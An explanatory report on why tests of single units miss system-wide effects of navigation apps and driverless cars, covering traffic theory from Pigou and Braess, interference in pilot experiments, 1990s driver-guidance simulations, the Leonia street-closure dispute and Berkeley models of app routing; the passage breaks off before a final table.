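# Monitoring and staged deployment of autonomous systems whose effects appear only at scale

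## What testing before release can and cannot show

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person directing each step, such as a driverless taxi, a navigation app that chooses routes, or an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer. Developers test these systems before release, but most tests examine one copy or a handful. Some effects appear only when thousands of copies share the same roads or depend on the same service, or when people have had years to change their habits. A system-wide effect is a change in the whole network or population that nobody can infer from the behaviour of one unit tested alone.

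Companies and regulators have two main ways to catch effects that appear only at scale. Staged deployment means releasing a system in steps, which may expand the number of systems in use, the places and conditions they operate in, or what they can do. Each step depends on evidence from the one before. Post-deployment monitoring means systematically collecting and reviewing data on use, incidents and effects after release. Both take time and money, so the need for them depends on what tests before release can find.

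A traffic example shows the difficulty. Suppose 1,000 drivers commute into a town by a main road, and the trip takes 30 minutes (the numbers are invented). A navigation app finds a side street that takes 20 minutes when empty, plus 2 minutes for every hundred cars that use it. The side street rejoins the main road just outside the town, and every hundred cars that merge there add 1 minute to the main-road trip. One driver who follows the app saves about ten minutes. If all 1,000 follow it, each trip takes 40 minutes, ten more than before. A driver who goes back to the main road alone gains nothing, because the merging traffic has made that trip 40 minutes long as well.

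No part of the app has failed, and its advice was never bad for the person who asked. Traffic theorists knew of such problems long before smartphones. The best-known example is Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) presents a simple model in which drivers choose routes using outdated travel times. When the information is delayed beyond a critical point, traffic starts to swing between routes in growing waves. The model suggests that having fewer drivers follow the advice may prevent this. In another model, from *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023), the share of drivers who use an app affects whether all the traffic can get through or some of it piles up at the starting point.

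### The usual tests

Makers of driverless cars commonly test them in four settings. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) compares three of these by how much the tester controls. Simulation gives the most control, because engineers choose the map, the weather and the movements of every other road user, and can stage situations too dangerous to try with people. But they observe only how the software responds to situations that somebody wrote, generated by computer or copied from recordings.

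A closed track adds a real vehicle with real brakes and sensors, but the objects around it still move according to a script. According to The BRAKE Report's *New Assessment and Testing Methodology for Vehicle Type Approval*, physical certification tests focus on scenarios that are technically difficult and likely to injure someone, and engineers also use them to check the simulator.

Tests on public roads expose the car to traffic that nobody controls. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* covers tests in which a trained person sits in the car ready to take over. These tests show how the car copes with ordinary traffic and whether its maker has merely tuned it to the known test scenarios, but Li and colleagues point out that they cover rare incidents poorly. In a small pilot, a few vehicles then carry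 real customers, and the operator learns how passengers behave, where pick-ups go wrong and what the neighbours complain about.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and the systems must match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Most of this testing evaluates the software of a single car, which engineers call the ego vehicle, and treats everything around it as background. A car can pass every test of this kind without its makers learning how a thousand such cars would affect a town.

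### Four reasons why tests miss an effect

An effect may be too rare to measure in testing before release. *Never feed it after midnight* (Moylan, 2020) cites a calculation by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that test cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to establish a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 percent.

A system's effect may depend on its adoption share, the fraction of vehicles or users that follow it. For example, a side street that takes 20 minutes when almost no vehicles follow the system takes 40 minutes when all of them do.

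People and institutions may adapt too slowly for a short trial to capture the effects. A commuter who can sleep in a driverless car might move farther from work, but probably not in the first month of a trial. The same difficulty arises with AI models that write text or make images. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) argues that tests of a model's capabilities are necessary but insufficient, and adds two layers of evaluation, one for how people interact with the system and one for its effects on society. In the paper's example of misinformation, a laboratory can measure how often a model produces false statements, but whether people lose trust in shared media as a result depends on their habits and expectations, and on whether fact-checking institutions exist.

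Many units may also fail from the same cause. Human drivers differ, so a confusing situation catches only some of them, but identical software reacts identically. Moylan warns that a single flaw can therefore affect every vehicle that runs the software. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event makes many units fail at the same time. For example, one outage can halt a whole fleet of taxis if they all need the same mobile network. There have been cases of robotaxi fleets stopping together since 2023.

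### What a one percent pilot measures

Let p be the adoption share and Y(p) the average outcome across users and non-users at that share. The total effect of full adoption is Y(1) − Y(0), the average outcome if everyone used the system minus the average outcome if nobody did. For the shortcut, average travel time is 30 minutes if nobody uses it and 40 if everyone does, so the total effect is 40 − 30 = +10 minutes.

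Now let ten of the 1,000 drivers try the app, so that p = 0.01. The natural way to judge the pilot is to compare the average trip of the users, T(p), with that of the other drivers, C(p). The rules of the example give

T(p) = 20 + 20p

C(p) = 30 + 10p

Y(p) = p·T(p) + (1 − p)·C(p) = 30 + 10p²

| Adoption share | Users, T(p) | Others, C(p) | Users minus others | Everyone, Y(p) | Change from Y(0) |
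|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 30 | – | 30 | 0 |
| 1% | 20.2 | 30.1 | −9.9 | 30.001 | +0.001 |
| 25% | 25 | 32.5 | −7.5 | 30.625 | +0.625 |
| 50% | 30 | 35 | −5 | 32.5 | +2.5 |
| 100% | 40 | – | – | 40 | +10 |

The pilot shows a saving of 9.9 minutes, but full adoption results in a loss of 10. Repeating the pilot in a hundred identical towns would give the same result each time, so the discrepancy isn't due to an unlucky choice of drivers. An analyst who compared the whole town before and during the pilot would have to detect a change of 0.06 seconds. Even a much larger trial would mislead. With half the town on the app, users' trips are still five minutes shorter than other drivers', although the average driver has lost two and a half minutes.

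The comparison between treated and untreated groups fails because of interference, which occurs when one participant's treatment changes another's outcome. Each extra car on the side street delays every other car there by 1.2 seconds. No driver would notice the delay from one other car, but 999 other cars would delay each driver by about 20 minutes.

Yu, Airoldi and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Total Treatment Effect in Randomized Experiments with Unknown Network Structure*, study the same quantity for vaccines, public health campaigns and social media. They write the outcome of person i as

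Yᵢ = αᵢ + βᵢzᵢ + Σₖ γₖᵢzₖ

where α is the person's baseline, z is 1 for someone who gets the treatment and 0 for someone who does not, β is the effect of one's own treatment, and each γ is the spillover from one other treated person k. The total effect of full adoption is the average of the β terms plus the average, over persons, of all the spillovers that land on each. In a small random pilot, spillovers fall on users and non-users almost equally. Subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels them, and only β remains.

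Yu and colleagues show that experimenters can recover the total effect under this model if they have average measurements from before the experiment and assume that spillovers simply add up. They name cases where this assumption fails, including effects that appear only once a minimum number of people have the treatment. A road that flows freely until it is nearly full looks much like one of those cases. According to *Exploiting Neighborhood Interference with Low Order Interactions under Unit Randomized Design* (2022), nobody can estimate the total effect under arbitrary interference without assuming something about the network or about how outcomes arise. In simulations on two real social networks, of 11,586 and 18,660 people, *Unbiased Estimation for Total Treatment Effect Under Interference Using Aggregated Dyadic Data* (2024) found two estimators biased at every treated share from 10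 to 90 percent, but the bias was smaller when the experiment included more of the population.

*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated the morning peak on real road maps of Florence, Milan and Rome. It gave a randomly chosen share of the cars routes from services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom, and raised that share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. It measured carbon dioxide emissions and the number of different roads in use, but did not report delay. In Rome, emissions under Bing Maps were lowest at a share of 20 percent, and at high shares they rose to 9.1 percent above the level with no app. In Milan, emissions under Google Maps and the TomTom services kept falling as adoption grew, and were 19 to 22 percent below the level with no app when every car used the service. Results at low adoption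 would not have shown this difference between the cities. The simulated cars got advice based on typical traffic, and live advice might change these figures.

### Unpredictable, or only untested?

People often call such effects "emergent". In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, suspects that most failures with this label were merely unexpected, though the word can suggest that nobody could have foreseen them. In what he calls weak emergence, the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts, but only a simulation will reveal it, because no description of the system is simpler than the system itself. In strong emergence, it is not obvious that anyone can compute the whole from the parts. Rushby notes that traffic jams also looked emergent until modellers added the rule that fast cars stuck behind slow ones have to brake. More refined models later predicted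 phantom jams, which form with no obstacle ahead.

Rushby describes two ways in which a system of correct parts can still fail. Engineers may verify every property they require but miss another that matters. Or they may verify that A works with B and with C, but overlook that a fault in C can disturb what A and B do together. He gives this as the reason the American aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines. The shortcut is a failure of the first kind. The app's makers checked that each route was quickest for the driver who asked, but nobody had listed the town's average travel time as a requirement.

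Moylan confusingly uses "strong emergence" for any behaviour that engineers discover only through simulation, testing or real operation. This definition depends on what the engineers know, so it is closer to ignorance in Rushby's sense than to unpredictability in principle. By this definition, effects of adoption share and common causes of failure are mostly things that nobody tested for. Rare events are often foreseeable but take a lot of testing to measure. Slow adaptation is the most plausibly unpredictable, because the habits involved have not formed yet and a modeller has to guess them.

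### How far better tests could go

If the main problem is ignorance of system-wide effects, better tests should find many of them before release. A simulator, unlike a city, can run the same morning twice, once with nobody on the system and once with everybody. The two runs give Y(0) and Y(1) directly, with no interference between two groups. An engineer can also cut the network connection of every simulated car at once and count how many block a junction.

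In *Ego2Flow*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a group test of this sort for driving software. They modelled parts of six American cities and ran 48 traffic scenarios in two settings, one with the same software in every car and one with it in about 30 percent of cars. They scored the traffic as a whole on measures including delay, completed trips, collisions, hard braking and energy use. An old rule-based controller came first with 71.8 points out of 100. The best of three learned drivers, LEAD, reached 54.2, although it performs strongly on Bench2Drive, a benchmark that judges one car at a time. One measure was how far a sudden slowdown spread to the cars behind. A score of 0.5 means that the worst-hit follower lost as much speed as the leader. The rule-based controller averaged 0.52 and LEAD 0.15, which suggests that with LEAD, slowdowns grew as they passed from car to car.

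The comparison somewhat favors the rule-based controllers, which read the state of the traffic straight from the simulator, while the learned drivers had to work from sensor data. Some of the gap may therefore come from perception errors. The published scores also average the results at shares of 30 and 100 percent, so they don't show how traffic changed between the two. Still, without putting anyone at risk, the test exposed weaknesses that a good score on Bench2Drive had not.

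Moylan, whose employer sells simulators, argues that engineers must simulate a car's surroundings as carefully as the car itself, because most surprises come from the surroundings. He describes OmniCAV, a project with British government funding that built a virtual copy of a 32-kilometre loop of Oxfordshire roads.

Even a simulation that matches reality supports only a limited claim, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of the field. UN guidelines recommend that testers compare virtual results with physical ones and justify any step beyond the scenarios they compared. No one can yet make that comparison for full adoption, because there is no city where every car drives itself. The higher the simulated adoption share, the more the result depends on assumptions about how people will behave.

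Regulators already rely partly on evidence gathered after release. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle rules, describes the draft UN regulations as relying more on safety management, a documented safety argument and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, advocacy director Stefano Ammirati said, "The true test of these systems will come from operational experience." *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) proposes feeding monitoring results back into the requirements and test cases.

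Incident reports work for crashes and breakdowns, but they would miss the shortcut, which slows the whole town without causing an incident in any car. Staged deployment could catch it, but only if somebody timed the drivers who never installed the app. Each stage would then show how the delay grows as more people use the app. Each driver loses 38 seconds when a quarter of the town uses it and two and a half minutes when half does.

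## What traffic theory predicted before navigation apps, 1920–2002

A shortcut that slows traffic across a whole town is a variation on a problem the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou described in 1920. He considered two roads between the same two places and pointed out that drivers who each pick the better road for themselves may divide between the two wastefully.

In a modern version with numbers, a wide road takes 60 minutes however many people use it. A narrow road takes no time when empty (unrealistic, but it keeps the arithmetic simple), and its travel time grows in proportion to its traffic, reaching 60 minutes when everyone uses it. The narrow road is quicker as long as anyone is left on the wide one, so drivers keep switching until everyone is on the narrow road and every trip takes 60 minutes. The narrow road then saves nobody any time. If half the drivers had stayed on the wide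 road, the average trip would have taken 45 minutes.

Now suppose that only people with a navigation app know about the narrow road, and let p be the adoption share. The average travel time is

Y(p) = 60(1 − p) + 60p × p = 60 − 60p + 60p²

Average travel time falls from 60 minutes to 45 as adoption rises to 50 percent, then climbs back to 60 at full adoption. In the earlier commuter example, every additional user made the average worse. Here, the average would improve at each step of a staged rollout up to 50 percent, and anyone who extrapolated from those steps would expect full adoption to be better still.

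In 1952 the British traffic researcher John Wardrop stated two principles that distinguish the outcome drivers reach on their own from the best possible outcome. In a user equilibrium, all the routes in use take equally long and no unused route is quicker, so no driver can save time by being the only one to switch. In a system optimum, the average travel time is as low as possible. The user equilibrium has everyone on the narrow road, while the system optimum splits drivers evenly.

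The user equilibrium and the system optimum differ because drivers ignore the delay they cause others. Someone who joins the narrow road spends 60p minutes on it, where p is the share of drivers who take it, and adds a total of 60p minutes to the other drivers' trips. At the system optimum, these two times add up to the 60 minutes the wide road takes, so 120p = 60 and p is one half. A toll on the narrow road worth 30 minutes of a driver's time would produce the same split, and Pigou proposed a tax of this kind. A navigation app that finds each user the quickest route tends instead to move traffic toward the user equilibrium, which may be a bad outcome.

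### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make the user equilibrium worse for everybody. In the usual example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. T is the number of drivers on a stretch of road.

| Stretch | Travel time in minutes |
|---|---|
| Start to A | T/100 |
| A to End | 45 |
| Start to B | 45 |
| B to End | T/100 |

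The two routes are mirror images, so 2,000 drivers take each, and every trip lasts 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then the city opens a link from A to B, so short that crossing it takes no time. The first driver to go from Start to A, across to B and on to End needs 20 + 20.01 = 40.01 minutes, and saves almost 25. Others follow. Suppose 2,500 drivers use the link while the remaining 1,500 still go from Start to B to End. The link's users now take 25 + 40 = 65 minutes, the same as before it opened, but the other 1,500 take 45 + 40 = 85, so they switch too. With all 4,000 on the link, each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes.

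No driver can save time by returning to an old route. A driver who goes back to the route through A spends 40 minutes getting to A, because everyone else is on that stretch too, and then 45 more getting to End. The route through B takes 45 minutes and then 40. Either trip takes 85 minutes, five more than using the link. Everyone would save 15 minutes if they all agreed not to use the link, but each driver would then gain by breaking the agreement.

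The example also works for partial adoption. Suppose that only an app's users know about the link, and that they come equally from the two old routes. At adoption share p, travel times in minutes are

Users: 40 + 40p

Others: 65 + 20p

Everyone, on average: 65 − 5p + 20p²

As with the commuters' shortcut, users have faster trips than other drivers at every share, by almost 25 minutes in a one percent pilot. But here the average trip time for everyone first falls slightly, to 64.7 minutes at a share of 12.5 percent. It returns to 65 minutes at 25 percent, then rises to 80.

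How often Braess's paradox occurs on real roads is hard to establish. In 1983 Steinberg and Zangwill concluded that, under their assumptions, a randomly chosen new route is about as likely to produce the paradox as not. After Stuttgart invested in its roads in 1969, traffic did not improve until the city closed a newly built section. In 1990 New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day and congestion in the area fell, but a one-day closure is weak evidence because many drivers may have stayed away.

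### The price of anarchy

The computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou gave the name "price of anarchy" to a measure of how much worse the outcome is when everyone chooses selfishly. In traffic, it is the average travel time in the worst user equilibrium divided by the average in the system optimum. It is 60/45 = 4/3 for the two roads and 80/64.7, or about 1.24, for Braess's network with the link open.

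Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the ratio cannot exceed 4/3 in any network with linear delays. Delays are linear if the travel time on each road is af + b, where f is the traffic on that road and a and b are nonnegative constants. In their proof, f is the traffic on a road in the user equilibrium and g is the traffic on the same road in the system optimum.

Freeze all travel times at their equilibrium values. Every driver already has the quickest route at those times, so moving drivers to the routes of the system optimum cannot lower the total:

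Σ(af + b)f ≤ Σ(af + b)g

Because (g − f/2)² is never negative, fg is at most g² + f²/4. Substituting this on the right gives

Σ(af + b)f ≤ Σ(ag + b)g + ¼Σaf²

The total travel time in equilibrium is at most the total time in the system optimum plus a term no larger than a quarter of the equilibrium total. Three quarters of the equilibrium total is therefore at most the optimal total, so the equilibrium total is at most 4/3 of the optimal total.

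This is fairly reassuring about navigation apps. Traffic before an app arrived cannot have been better than the system optimum, so an app that brings everyone to the user equilibrium can lengthen the average trip by at most a third. But the proof assumes that the number of trips stays the same, that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, and that drivers have settled on their routes. It also assumes that the time on a road depends only on the traffic on that road. The commuter example breaks this last condition because cars merging from the side street delay drivers on the main road, although its ratio of 40 to 30 happens to equal 4/3.

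Real delays also rise faster than linearly with traffic. In a US Bureau of Public Roads formula that American planners have long used, delay grows with the fourth power of traffic. If the narrow road in Pigou's example behaved that way and still took 60 minutes when full, the user equilibrium would remain at 60 minutes, but the best possible average would be about 28. The price of anarchy would be 2.15, and it grows without limit as the power increases.

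### In-car information around 1990

All this theory assumes drivers know which route is quickest. Around 1990 most of them did not, and engineers in Japan, Europe and the United States were testing in-car devices to tell them. *Framework and Models for the Provision of Real-Time Driver Information* (Kaysi, 1992), an MIT doctoral thesis, reviewed these trials. One on the Santa Monica Freeway corridor in Los Angeles had 25 equipped cars, another in Orlando was to have 100, and planners in Chicago hoped for almost 4,000. In an earlier experiment in Tokyo, drivers with the device saved 9 to 14 percent of their travel time when few cars had one.

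Trials of 25 or 100 cars measure what a driver gains from knowing more than everyone else. In *Dynamic network models and driver information systems* (1991), Moshe Ben-Akiva, André de Palma and Isam Kaysi considered what might happen when that advantage disappears. They extended a model of how drivers choose routes and departure times to include how drivers acquire and absorb information. They argued that better information could do harm as well as good, and left the size of the effects to further research.

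Kaysi's thesis, which Ben-Akiva supervised, describes two ways traffic information can do harm. The first is concentration. Without information, drivers have different and partly mistaken ideas of which route is quickest, so they spread out over the network. Once they all know the true travel times, drivers with similar preferences crowd onto the same roads at the same hours. The second is overreaction, which occurs when so many drivers respond to a report of congestion that they move the congestion to another road. Traffic may then swing back and forth between the two roads. Kaysi mentions that a French radio service advising holidaymakers on when and how to travel had this problem. In a 1979 simulation by Kobayashi, swings could appear when 90 percent of drivers followed shortest-route guidance.

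Better forecasts should reduce overreaction, which occurs because neither the drivers nor the system predicts how everyone else will respond to the same news. But concentration happens even when drivers are perfectly rational. Kaysi cites work by Arnott and colleagues that modeled one or two routes whose capacity or traffic varies from day to day. For some parameter values, perfect information left drivers worse off on average than no information.

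### Simulating the share of informed drivers

Researchers could not equip half a city's drivers with guidance to test its effects, so they used computer simulations. Kaysi simulated a morning rush in which drivers chose between two routes, both with bottlenecks. On average, one serious accident per morning halved the capacity of a road. He varied the share of guided drivers from none to all and ran 200 simulated days for each setting. Without guidance, the average delay was about 27.5 minutes.

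The most accurate guidance reduced the average delay by 4.6 percent when only 20 to 30 percent of drivers had it. Most of the methods tested were better than no guidance only until about 70 percent of drivers had them. This was mainly because of overreaction. The system updated its advice every two and a half minutes and sent all guided drivers the same way between updates. The recommended route stayed faster if a few extra cars took it, but a large number congested it. When a high share of drivers had guidance, as few as half of them ended up on the faster route, which was no better than chance.

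Guidance helped the worst trips more than the average trip. Kaysi found that it reduced the longest delay among guided drivers by about 26 percent when a tenth of drivers had it, and by about 18 percent when all of them did. The assessment of full adoption therefore depended partly on whether one considered the average trip or the worst ones.

Kaysi also removed most of the losses. His improved system predicted how drivers would respond to its advice, and if their response would make the advice wrong, it split them between the routes. With this check and new advice every 30 seconds, average delay hardly rose when a high share of drivers used the system. This is a serious argument against treating high adoption as harmful in itself, because much of the harm in this model came from crude guidance. But Kaysi admitted that the models and traffic data such a system needed were not yet good enough.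 His results also came from two very small networks, in which drivers did not change their departure times.

The simulated gains would have been very hard to detect on a real road. With half the drivers guided, the average delay fell by 0.8 minutes, while the morning average varied from day to day with a standard deviation of about 8.5 minutes. Kaysi could detect the difference because he ran the same accidents with and without guidance. An analyst comparing different mornings would need about 1,750 of each kind, or almost seven years of weekdays with guidance and as many without, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard.

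Hani Mahmassani and R. Jayakrishnan, at the University of Texas at Austin, studied the same question with more attention to how people behave. *System performance and user response under real-time information* (1991) describes their simulation of a congested commuting corridor. They moved cars in bundles at the speed of the surrounding traffic and let each informed driver change route at every junction. They varied the fraction of drivers with a device and how readily those drivers switched.

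In a later, longer report, *In-Vehicle Information Systems for Network Traffic Control* (1992), Jayakrishnan and Mahmassani used a network resembling the centre of Austin. They concluded that equipping fewer than 30 percent of drivers might provide almost all the benefit. At higher shares, traffic could get worse, depending on the network.

A year later the group moved part of the work to California and turned the program into a simulator called DYNASMART. Jayakrishnan, Cohen and colleagues (1993), in *A Simulation-based Framework for the Analysis of Traffic Networks*, first tested it on a made-up network of one freeway and several main streets, with about 31,000 cars entering in 35 minutes. Drivers in the model switched routes only if the saving was large enough, and the researchers varied that threshold. When informed drivers needed a saving of about 10 percent, the average trip became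 up to 7.5 percent shorter. Most of that improvement appeared by the time a quarter of drivers had information, and some of it disappeared when all drivers had it.

The drivers most reluctant to switch routes, who would do so only to halve their travel time, sometimes made traffic slower than it was with no information. They had switched early in their trips to roads that later filled up, and then would not switch again. The authors warned that random variation in such a small network was considerable and called the results illustrative.

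They then simulated part of Anaheim, a city near Los Angeles with a dense grid of main streets and five freeways. In the 45 minutes they measured, 47,481 cars entered, and the average trip took 12.28 minutes without the devices. This time the largest saving was between 5.7 and 9.3 percent, depending on how readily drivers switched routes, and it came when 90 or 100 percent of them had information. When half of them had it, the saving was at least 80 percent as large. Informing drivers never made the average trip longer.

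| Simulated roads | Source | Largest cut in average time or delay | Share of informed drivers | With everyone informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes with bottlenecks | Kaysi | 4.6% | 20–30% | Gain lost with the basic guidance |
| One freeway and main streets | Jayakrishnan and colleagues | 7.5% | Most of the gain by 25% | Smaller gain |
| Anaheim | Jayakrishnan and colleagues | 5.7–9.3% | 90–100% | At or slightly below the largest gain |
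| London | British government laboratory, cited by Kaysi | 6.2% | 100% | Largest gain |

### Why the answers differed

One likely reason is the number of alternative routes. When there are only two, drivers who leave one all end up on the other, but a grid like Anaheim's gives them more routes to choose from. Jayakrishnan and colleagues also noticed that drivers in Anaheim who switched for any saving, however small, almost always did best, whereas in the corridor from their 1991 work, which had few alternatives, switching so readily was not always best.

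The benefit also depended on the amount of traffic. The Anaheim simulation had fairly light congestion, and the authors expected the advantage of having a device to shrink faster on busier roads. They also simulated crowds leaving a game at Anaheim Stadium. When 5,000 cars left, informing more than 25 percent of drivers added little benefit. With 10,000 or 15,000 cars, the threshold was 50 percent. The roads were the same in each case, so a figure that was correct for an ordinary evening would have been wrong on the night of a big game.

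The studies also differed in what they assumed uninformed drivers knew. In the Anaheim simulation, these drivers followed routes from a user equilibrium for ordinary traffic, as experienced commuters might. In the smaller network, they took whichever route was quickest when they set out and stuck to it. The London study assumed that they knew the average conditions but not the day's. The worse their routes are to begin with, the more information can help. By the mid-1990s, researchers were studying these assumptions in their own right. Hall's *Route choice and advanced traveler information systems* (1996) examined how they affect simulation results, including those on market penetration, the industry's term for adoption share. This mattered because a US national project on intelligent transport had made traveller information central to its estimate of benefits.

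Years before phone navigation apps existed, researchers had predicted that the benefit of route advice would depend on how many people followed it, but they had not worked out how large the effect would be in a particular city. Their estimates of the best adoption share ranged from 20 to 100 percent. A planner could not have predicted from the theory alone that Rome and Milan would differ as they did in later simulations with commercial navigation services.

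## Navigation apps in mass use, 2013–2026

Navigation apps reached most drivers through individual downloads, without the staged trials that might have found what share of drivers using them would be best for a city. A Pew survey cited in Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018) found that by 2015, 90 percent of American smartphone owners used their phones for driving directions at least some of the time. Many of the first reports of trouble came from people who lived beside crowded highways.

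### Leonia, New Jersey

Leonia is a borough of about 9,200 people, a mile west of the George Washington Bridge into New York. Drivers had cut through it for decades to avoid queues on the highway. In WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018), police chief Tom Rowe blamed the recent influx on apps like Waze and said his force of 18 officers could not cope. Mayor Judah Zeigler said traffic on Fort Lee Road had grown from 4,000 vehicles a day in 2014 to 14,000 in 2017. Engineers design a street of this class for fewer than 6,300 vehicles a day, according to Cabannes's doctoral thesis, *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (University of California, Berkeley, 2022).

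On January 22, 2018, Leonia closed 60 streets from 6 to 10 a.m. and from 4 to 9 p.m. every day to drivers who neither lived in the borough nor had a destination there. Violators faced a $200 fine. In CBS New York's *NJ Town Wants Residential Streets Removed From Navigational Apps*, Zeigler said the main reason for the law was to make Waze, Google Maps and other apps remove Leonia's streets from their routes.

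The Press Group's *Concerns over Leonia road closures* reports that traffic in the borough improved, but that the closures seemed to cause problems in neighbouring Englewood and shopkeepers complained of lost revenue. This is another example of interference, because if some of the traffic moved to Englewood, anyone who used Englewood as the comparison town would have overestimated the benefit of the closures.

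Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who commuted through Leonia, sued within days. She told a reporter that if every town did the same, everyone would have to use a highway to get anywhere (BTPM, 2018). The state transportation department joined the case, and on August 30 the court declared the ordinances void on the narrow ground that the closures affected a state road and the town had not obtained the department's approval (Bariso, 2018, *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*). Leonia passed new ordinances in September. In October the judge told it to cover its signs and stop enforcing the restrictions (The Press Group, *Englewood ‘In Limbo’ as Leonia Street Fight Continues*).

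The state's transportation commissioner then rejected the new ordinances without examining the town's traffic evidence. In 2020, an appeals court ordered her to examine it (*In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17*). She did, and rejected the ordinances again. The same court upheld that decision in April 2022 (*In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17*).

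By then Leonia and the commissioner disagreed about whether the problem existed. Leonia cited three years of traffic counts. The commissioner replied that the town still relied on a report from 1998, and that the state's counts did not show that Leonia's rush-hour traffic came from drivers leaving the highways to reach the bridge.

### What traffic counts can show

Such disputes are hard to settle because a traffic counter records how many cars pass a point but not where they came from or where they are going. If the count on a side street triples, the cause may be apps or a new office park in the town. Cabannes argues that only trajectories, which are records of each vehicle's route, can distinguish between these causes. App companies collect trajectories from their users' phones, but as of 2022 he knew of no traffic control centre or city engineer in the United States or Europe with access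 to such data.

He uses a stretch of Interstate 210 near Los Angeles to illustrate how much the available data can show. On March 10, 2014, the highway was the quickest route until about 4 p.m. For the next hour, it and four parallel routes took almost the same time, as they would in a user equilibrium. From 2013 to 2017, rush-hour traffic grew by half at one exit that Google Maps often recommended, and it tripled at another. Between 2014 and 2015, travel time on the parallel routes rose by about five minutes, or 20 percent, while the highway trip stayed at around 15 minutes.

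The highway did not become faster, possibly because new drivers replaced those who left or because too few cars left to make a difference on a road where each lane can carry about 2,000 an hour. All of this is consistent with apps sending drivers onto side streets, but population growth could explain some of it. Experienced commuters can also equalize travel times across routes without apps.

Some towns did obtain trajectories or similar evidence. In Fremont, near San Francisco, a study found that during the 2019 afternoon rush, 10 percent of the traffic expected on Interstate 680 was using two local roads instead. In nearby Pleasanton, cut-through traffic made up 84 percent of the cars on one residential street in 2016. A modest share of a highway's traffic can be most of the traffic on a small street. But trajectories show which way a driver went, not why. Silicon Valley gained 152,000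 jobs between 2014 and 2018 but only 28,000 homes, and 86,000 of the new workers lived north or east of Fremont. Many of them would have looked for a way around the highway with or without an app.

### The Berkeley models

Alexandre Bayen's group at Berkeley used models to isolate the effect of the apps. *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016) divides drivers into two classes. App users take the quickest route, while the others favour highways because they know little about minor roads or current traffic. *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications* (Thai, Laurent and Bayen, 2017) explains how to find the resulting traffic pattern. A computer puts all drivers on the routes that look best to them, recalculates the travel times, moves some drivers to routes that now look better, and repeats this until no driver would switch.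 The researchers then raise the share of app users and repeat the calculation.

Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018) excerpts a research group's results for Los Angeles. App routing could add 340,000 vehicle-miles an hour to local roads, a threefold increase, while reducing traffic on high-capacity roads by only 10 percent. Total distance driven fell because the routes were more efficient, so the main roads must have lost more miles than the local roads gained. They must therefore have carried over 3.4 million vehicle-miles an hour to begin with. Moving a tenth of that traffic can fill many residential streets while leaving the highways busy. Anyone who monitored only total distance would have recorded an improvement despite the added traffic on local roads.

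Cabannes, a member of the group, measured how much time the average driver could still save by being the only one to change route. If T(p) is the travel time of app users and C(p) that of other drivers at adoption share p, then for a single trip between two places

Average possible saving = (1 − p) × (C(p) − T(p))

App users have nothing to gain from switching routes, because they are already on the quickest one. Cabannes proved that in his model the possible saving from switching never rises as adoption grows, and that it reaches zero at full adoption. Apps therefore move traffic toward a user equilibrium, whether or not that shortens the average trip. For the commuters' shortcut into town, the possible saving is 10(1 − p)² minutes, which falls from ten minutes to zero as adoption (p) rises, while the average trip grows from 30 minutes to 40. A company that judged its app by how often users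 were on the quickest available route would see steady progress even as the average trip got longer.

In one of Cabannes's examples, 20,000 vehicles an hour want to use a highway with a capacity of 6,000, and there are two side roads with capacities of 2,000 each. Without an app, everyone stays on the highway. App users fill one side road and then the other, until 18 percent of drivers have the app and all three routes take equally long. Further adoption has no effect. By his delay formula, the highway trip then takes about half as long as before, so drivers without the app also benefit. But the demand in this example is twice what all three roads can carry, so 18 percent is not a useful estimate for a real town.

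He then modelled the whole Los Angeles basin, with 96,077 pairs of starting points and destinations. For one busy trip, from near Compton to north of Burbank, app users had a shortcut that stayed the fastest route until 35 percent of drivers had the app. By then, drivers making other trips had congested it. A test limited to drivers making that one trip could have missed this congestion.

These calculations treat traffic as a steady flow. Cabannes also simulated individual cars around Interstate 210, where over 75,000 vehicles an hour entered the network, and varied the share of app users for one trip from 10 to 90 percent. The possible saving fell overall as the share grew, but rose slightly at 30, 50, 80 and 90 percent. These increases were the overreaction that Kaysi had found thirty years earlier, and they occurred because the simulated app did not predict the effect of its own advice.

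Whether apps make the average trip shorter depends on what drivers would do without them. Cabannes shows this with two versions of Braess's network, each with the same roads and 100 drivers. Drivers without the app know only the route over the new link in one version, and only the two old routes in the other. His travel times give the following average trip times, in arbitrary units:

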